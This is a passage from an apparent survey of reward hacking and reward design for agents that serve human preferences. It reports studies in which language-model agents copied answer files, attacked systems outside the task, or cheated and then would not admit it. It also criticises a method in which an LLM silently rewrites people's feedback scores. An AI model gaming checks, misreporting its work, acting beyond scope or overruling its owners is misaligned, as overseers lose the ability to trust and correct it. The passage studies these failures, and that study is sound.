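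*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that raises the *proxy reward*, which the system optimises, while lowering the *true reward*, which its developers would be happy to see optimised. For an agent meant to serve both a task and human preferences, the true reward has to include both. If it covered only the task, a robot that took a detour to spare some flowers would count as hacking its reward.

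In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) group reward hacks by what the agent exploits. A language model might pad its answers because a reward model favours length, or invent the reasoning behind a correct answer. It might also learn the weaknesses of its judge, or tamper with the tests. In their account, all of these hacks arise because developers compress many human concerns into a single score, and training then finds behaviour that gets the same score as what the developers wanted.

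The evidence on agents trained on generated reward code consists of individual cases, such as the agent that walked in circles and the humanoid in the In-Context Preference Learning trials that "jumped" by lifting one leg. The audit didn't measure how often agents exploited their rewards.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents that are themselves language models cheat, though it tested finished models rather than training them on a preference reward. It gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks, such as searching logs or speeding up a program, in which they could use tools and had opportunities to cheat. One task was to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them in two steps. Its output was correct, so a measure of task success alone would have missed the exploit.

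The models exploited such openings in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never did so on the standard tasks, but did in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on harder versions. All 13 models had rates at least as high on the harder versions, where doing the task honestly took more steps but cheating was no more difficult. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These two models share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero then learned mainly by reinforcement learning. Their later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

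The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. Every model tested tried to cheat in some of the institute's cybersecurity tasks, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

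AISI counted prohibited or out-of-scope actions in offensive hacking tasks, and Thaman counted exploits in ordinary data work, so the results aren't directly comparable. They also don't provide an estimate for the parcel robot, because it can't open the file that contains its reward function.

In Thaman's tests, closing loopholes through stricter checks, protected files and less access to irrelevant data cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. (The 13 published rates average 4.6%, so the 6.5% probably includes other runs.) For generated reward code, the nearest equivalent is to give each bonus only once per episode. This would have stopped the DoorKey agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly, although *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that even a one-time bonus can change which behaviour is best.

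Biddulph and Carroll tested a way to remove reward hacks after they appear. A program repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to increase a proxy reward, while the model's weights stayed fixed. In one setting, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the model earned proxy reward by following it. The resulting instructions described the hack in plain words. When another language model deleted those passages, hacking decreased and the true reward rose, though the proxy reward fell somewhat.

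An owner could likewise delete a line of code that rewards the robot for loitering. But the model that edited the instructions had been told which hack to look for, while an owner who reads the code before training has to notice the problem unaided.

### Correcting feedback or overruling people

All of these tests assume that somebody knows what the person wants. But people's feedback can be hasty or inconsistent, and Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, propose using a language model to check it. In their simulation, a car on a four-lane highway receives a feedback score for its actions in addition to the task reward. A small Mistral model receives a description of each step along with the score, and if it classifies the score as biased, it substitutes its own.

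With unbiased feedback, the car earned an average task reward of 28.472 and completed all 40 steps. With "aggressive" feedback it earned 9.006 and lasted about ten steps, and with "conservative" feedback it earned 7.039 and lasted about eight. When the language model corrected the feedback, the reward returned to 28.472.

Handwritten rules, not people, generated all the "human" feedback, and the researchers decided which rules were ideal. The conservative rules are an odd imitation of a cautious person because they score lane changes the same way as the aggressive rules, and both sets reward speeding up and penalise braking when a collision is possible. The method's description also specifies correction only for the aggressive feedback.

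Agents trained on unbiased, corrected or purely model-generated feedback all earned exactly 28.472. They also scored zero on a measure that adds up lane changes, low rewards, collisions and changes of speed, so they had probably all learned to stay in one lane at a constant speed. An agent trained without feedback might have learned the same thing, but the results don't include one. The language model may therefore have helped only by removing harmful scores, which would explain the perfect recovery.

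Changing a person's feedback corrects it only if the feedback conflicts with that person's own standard. If the parcel robot's owner has asked it to protect the flowers and then accidentally gives a high score to a trip across them, a model can point out the contradiction. But if the owner consistently accepts trampled flowers in exchange for speed, a model that changes the scores to favor the flowers is overruling the owner.

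In Nazir and Banerjee's published example, the language model labeled a neutral feedback score of 0 as biased and changed it to 0.3, partly because the task reward for that step was 0.73 and there had been no collision. Nothing in the example suggests that the original score was a slip or contradicted an earlier statement.

Using the task reward as evidence against the feedback is a particular problem when following a preference lowers that reward. A manager who wants more calls to older mothers may approve a schedule that reduces total listening. A model that treats the lower task reward as a sign that the feedback is biased would raise the scores of schedules with more listening, and so remove the trade-off the manager asked for. The system would look more accurate when judged by task reward, but it would serve the manager less well.

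A safer design would flag a suspicious score, show the person which earlier statement it contradicts, and leave the score alone unless they change it. Designers have good reasons to overrule some feedback, such as a reward for driving into other cars, but they can state these limits openly as constraints so that people can object. If a model silently edits the scores, nobody can tell afterwards which preferences came from people.

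### Using the reason behind a choice

Honest, consistent feedback can still produce the wrong reward model. Suppose the shortcut is sunny and the detour is shaded in every recorded trip. If an owner keeps choosing the detour, the model may learn to reward shade, and that reward fails when the weather changes.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each comparison, such as "because the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A trainable network turns the robot's behaviour $\tau$ into another vector, $\phi(\tau)$. The method then splits $\phi(\tau)$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

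$$\phi_{\parallel}(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp}(\tau) = \phi(\tau) - \phi_{\parallel}(\tau)$$

Each part contributes to the reward. Training pushes the network to account for the choice through the part that matches the reason. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remainder to contribute equally for both behaviours.

In one test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube always had the same colour in the training data for each task, and the researchers then swapped the colours. When the task was to pick up the cube, a reward learned from that task's comparisons alone predicted the right preference 54% of the time after the swap, barely better than chance. A reward learned with reasons from two tasks was right 82% of the time. When the robot worked from camera images, the figures were 16.7% and 70.7%. Because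 16.7% is far below chance, the reward learned from comparisons alone was mostly tracking colour.

Reasons didn't help on every task. With four training tasks, the stricter version scored 86.0% on pulling the cube, compared with 90.7% for ordinary comparisons from the same tasks. The method didn't need a reason for every comparison. When only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, accuracy on picking up the cube was still 78.3%.

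Hwang and colleagues generated the preferences and reasons automatically, and the reason for handling one cube rather than the other was always correct. Real people may give incomplete reasons or make them up after choosing. The researchers acknowledge that reasons may be noisy in practice and that they tested the method only in simulation.

A reason also identifies what mattered but not how much. If the owner chooses the detour "because it spares the flowers", the stricter version trains the rest of the reward to be equal for both trips, even though the detour takes three more steps. The learned reward may then fail to penalize delay. Adding the original task reward would restore that penalty.

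### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

A designer can check a reward before training by comparing its ranking of behaviours with a person's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a measure for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person compares pairs of behaviours, and a program checks which behaviour in each pair earns the higher return. As Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, write it, the coefficient is

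$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only for the person. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

Suppose the parcel robot's owner likes the plain detour best, the detour after a one-step wait second, and the short cut least. The table shows how the coefficient changes with the penalty for stepping on the flowers.

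| Penalty | Short cut | Detour | Wait, then detour | Coefficient | Best trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.3 | −0.33 | short cut |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 0.33 | detour |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 1 | detour |

The penalty of 3 already makes the robot behave as the owner wants, although its coefficient is only 0.33. But a perfect coefficient doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The bonus of 2 for each step off the flowers ranks the detour above the short cut, so its coefficient is 1 on that pair, yet a robot trained with it circles the lawn. The comparisons therefore need to include the trained agent's own behaviour, not only trips thought of beforehand.

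Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners adjusted eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander, trying to match an expert's choices between videos. All eleven saw the return of each video under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five ($p = 0.042$). The six also reported lower mental workload.

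The study is small, and the 20% figure has a standard error of 20 points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the others' almost never did. The expert was one of the researchers, and the preference was mainly about landing on the pad, which is the task itself. No comparable study has yet tested the coefficient with a preference that competes with the task.

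Even with the coefficient, participants changed the reward weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, these models produced more distinct driving styles than models trained with the standard method of learning from comparisons.

Other researchers have used the coefficient without a person's ranking. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compared the rewards learned by five methods with the rewards built into three simulated movement tasks. The coefficients ranged from −0.01 to 0.88, so some learned rewards produced rankings almost unrelated to those from the built-in reward. A program can use the built-in reward to rank any number of behaviours, but this doesn't show whether people would agree with the rankings.

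### Measuring both aims

Simulated preferences have a similar weakness. When researchers write both the command and its correct interpretation, as Behari and colleagues did for ARMMAN's calls, they can test only whether the system recovers their own interpretation. Simulated preferences are still useful for finding faults in a method because they are easy to produce, repeatable and free of noise.

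A program can check a coverage target by counting calls, so no judge is needed. This makes the count a good measure when the manager chose the target, but not when a language model or a prompt template supplied it. The count also leaves out losses among people the instruction doesn't mention.

Language models can judge qualities that are hard to count, and on narrow questions they can come close to human judgment. Biddulph and Carroll had two people label 120 examples each, using the same instructions as their model judges. The judges agreed with the people 88% of the time, compared with 93% agreement between the two people. But the questions were fairly specific, such as whether an answer contained genuine self-criticism. Agreement may be lower on vaguer questions, such as whether a schedule favours older mothers "slightly". A model that also supplied the training reward isn't an independent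 judge of the trained agent.

People's own judgments are the most direct evidence of whether an agent satisfies their preferences, but they are scarce, and In-Context Preference Learning's human trials were small. People can also judge only the results they are shown. A manager who sees only coverage can't know how many mothers stopped listening, and needs both results to judge whether the trade-off is acceptable.

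None of these studies reports a deployment that measured both task performance and people's satisfaction with how an agent followed their stated preference. ARMMAN's field trials involved no language model, and the methods that use language models to plan ARMMAN's calls were tested only in simulation. Torne and colleagues ran their robot arm on test tasks.

ARMMAN's earlier trials suggest how to run such a test. The programme could ask managers for a preference and the largest drop in listening they would accept, then randomly assign mothers to the existing schedule or the shaped one. It would record listening and coverage in both groups, including for mothers not mentioned in the preference. Managers could then say which group's results they would choose, without knowing which schedule produced them.
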